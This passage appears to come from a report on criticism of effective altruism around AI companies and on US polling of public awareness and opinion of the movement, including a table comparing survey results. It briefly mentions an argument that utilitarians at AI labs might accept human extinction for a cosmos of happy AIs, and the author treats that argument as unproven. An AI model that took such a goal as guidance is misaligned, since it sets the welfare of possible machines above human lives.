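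A conflict of interest does not show that anyone has kept quiet. Members of the movement had been attacking Anthropic since at least 2025, and Irving signed the November statement although his organisation's largest known backer was funded mainly by Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor. Williams's case would be stronger with an example of a group that softened its criticism to protect a grant, or of a donor who refused to fund opposition to Anthropic. It would be weaker if Anthropic's newly rich employees funded the company's critics.

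The second half of the complaint concerns beliefs. Some effective altruists think that AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, and many are drawn to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. In an essay for the same publication as Williams's, Hendrycks argued that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. The memo that circulated in the White House had similarly accused the movement of preferring possible machine minds to Americans. The memo was written for a president who wants faster AI development, while Williams wanted it stopped. Either side can cite a few philosophers' arguments, but these do not establish how many effective altruists, let alone how many lab employees, would accept human extinction in return for happy machines.

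### What the public thinks

Far fewer Americans know about effective altruism (EA) than say they do. Just before the OpenAI crisis, the polling company YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with EA. Moss (2023), in *Are 1-in-5 Americans familiar with EA?*, thought this extremely unlikely. Moss works at Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement. In the group's own earlier survey, 19% of respondents said they knew the term, but only about 2.6% seemed to know it after checks.

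The group has since run a larger project called Pulse. *Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and Moss, 2024) reported the first wave, and Rethink Priorities published the second in 2025. In the second, respondents picked the terms they recognised from a list. Those who picked EA and thought they understood it had to explain it briefly in their own words. The researchers judged the explanations by a loose standard and a strict one. The loose standard accepted a vague grasp of some core ideas, while the strict one required an unmistakable reference to those ideas or to people associated with the movement. The list also included an invented term, "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which 8% of respondents claimed to know.

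| Survey | When | US adults asked | Claimed to know EA | Knew it after checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Reported by November 2023 | 1,000 | 22% | Not tested |
| Rethink Priorities, earlier survey | Before November 2023 | 6,130 | 19% | About 2.6% |
| Pulse, first wave | July–September 2024 | 4,890 | 12% | 2% loose, under 1% strict |
| Pulse, second wave | February–April 2025 | About 5,600 | 12% | 1–2% loose, under 1% strict |

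The figures suggest that the November 2023 crisis did not make effective altruism widely known, despite extensive coverage. They don't show that awareness fell, since the earlier survey may have used different questions and checks. By early 2025, 62% of Americans had heard of OpenAI, 20% of Sam Bankman-Fried and 18% of Sam Altman. About 1% claimed to know of 80,000 Hours.

Opinion of EA is harder to measure because so few people have one. In the first wave, 51% of those who met the strict standard felt positive about EA and 38% felt negative. Fewer than 49 of the 4,890 respondents met that standard, and in a simple random sample of that size the margin of error would be about 14 points either way. Rethink Priorities found no reliable difference between the first wave and the second, in which 65–70% were positive and 20–28% negative, depending on the standard. Neither wave can be used to measure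 how the crisis affected the movement's reputation, because there is no comparable measurement of opinion from before it.

People who had heard of FTX rated EA lower than people who had not, by 4.4 to 5.6 on average among those who met the strict standard. The scandal may have lowered their opinion of EA, but they probably also follow business and technology news more closely and may have seen other criticisms there, including the accusations about OpenAI's board.

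The poll closest to the crisis, conducted on 29 and 30 November 2023 by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for regulation, was on a different question. AIPI's *Americans Believe Sam Altman Saga Underscores Need for Government Regulations* reported that most Americans surveyed thought Altman's dismissal and return had increased the need to regulate AI. Voters also viewed e/acc unfavourably after the pollsters described it. An advocacy group chose the questions and the description, so the results are weak evidence of what people thought unprompted. Still, they give no sign that the public had accepted the industry's view that cautious directors were the danger in the crisis.

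Rethink Priorities also told people who had never heard of EA that effective altruists use reasoning and evidence to find the best ways of doing good, with causes including global poverty, factory farming and AI. Of these, 57% responded positively, 36% were neutral and 7% responded negatively. Democrats were more favourable than Republicans, by 67% to 50%. Support had fallen slightly since the first wave, most among Republicans, older people and those with less formal education. The decline came more than a year before the Department of War's posts against the movement, so the posts cannot have caused it, though they may have reduced support further.

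By autumn 2026 many more Americans had probably heard of effective altruism, usually in less friendly words than those of the 2025 survey. Shultz quotes an October cover story in The Economist that described a movement of "complex, even bizarre, moral calculations". The 36% who were neutral in the survey had heard only a few sentences written by a group close to the movement. They could have answered quite differently if they had first heard of it from the Pentagon's posts.
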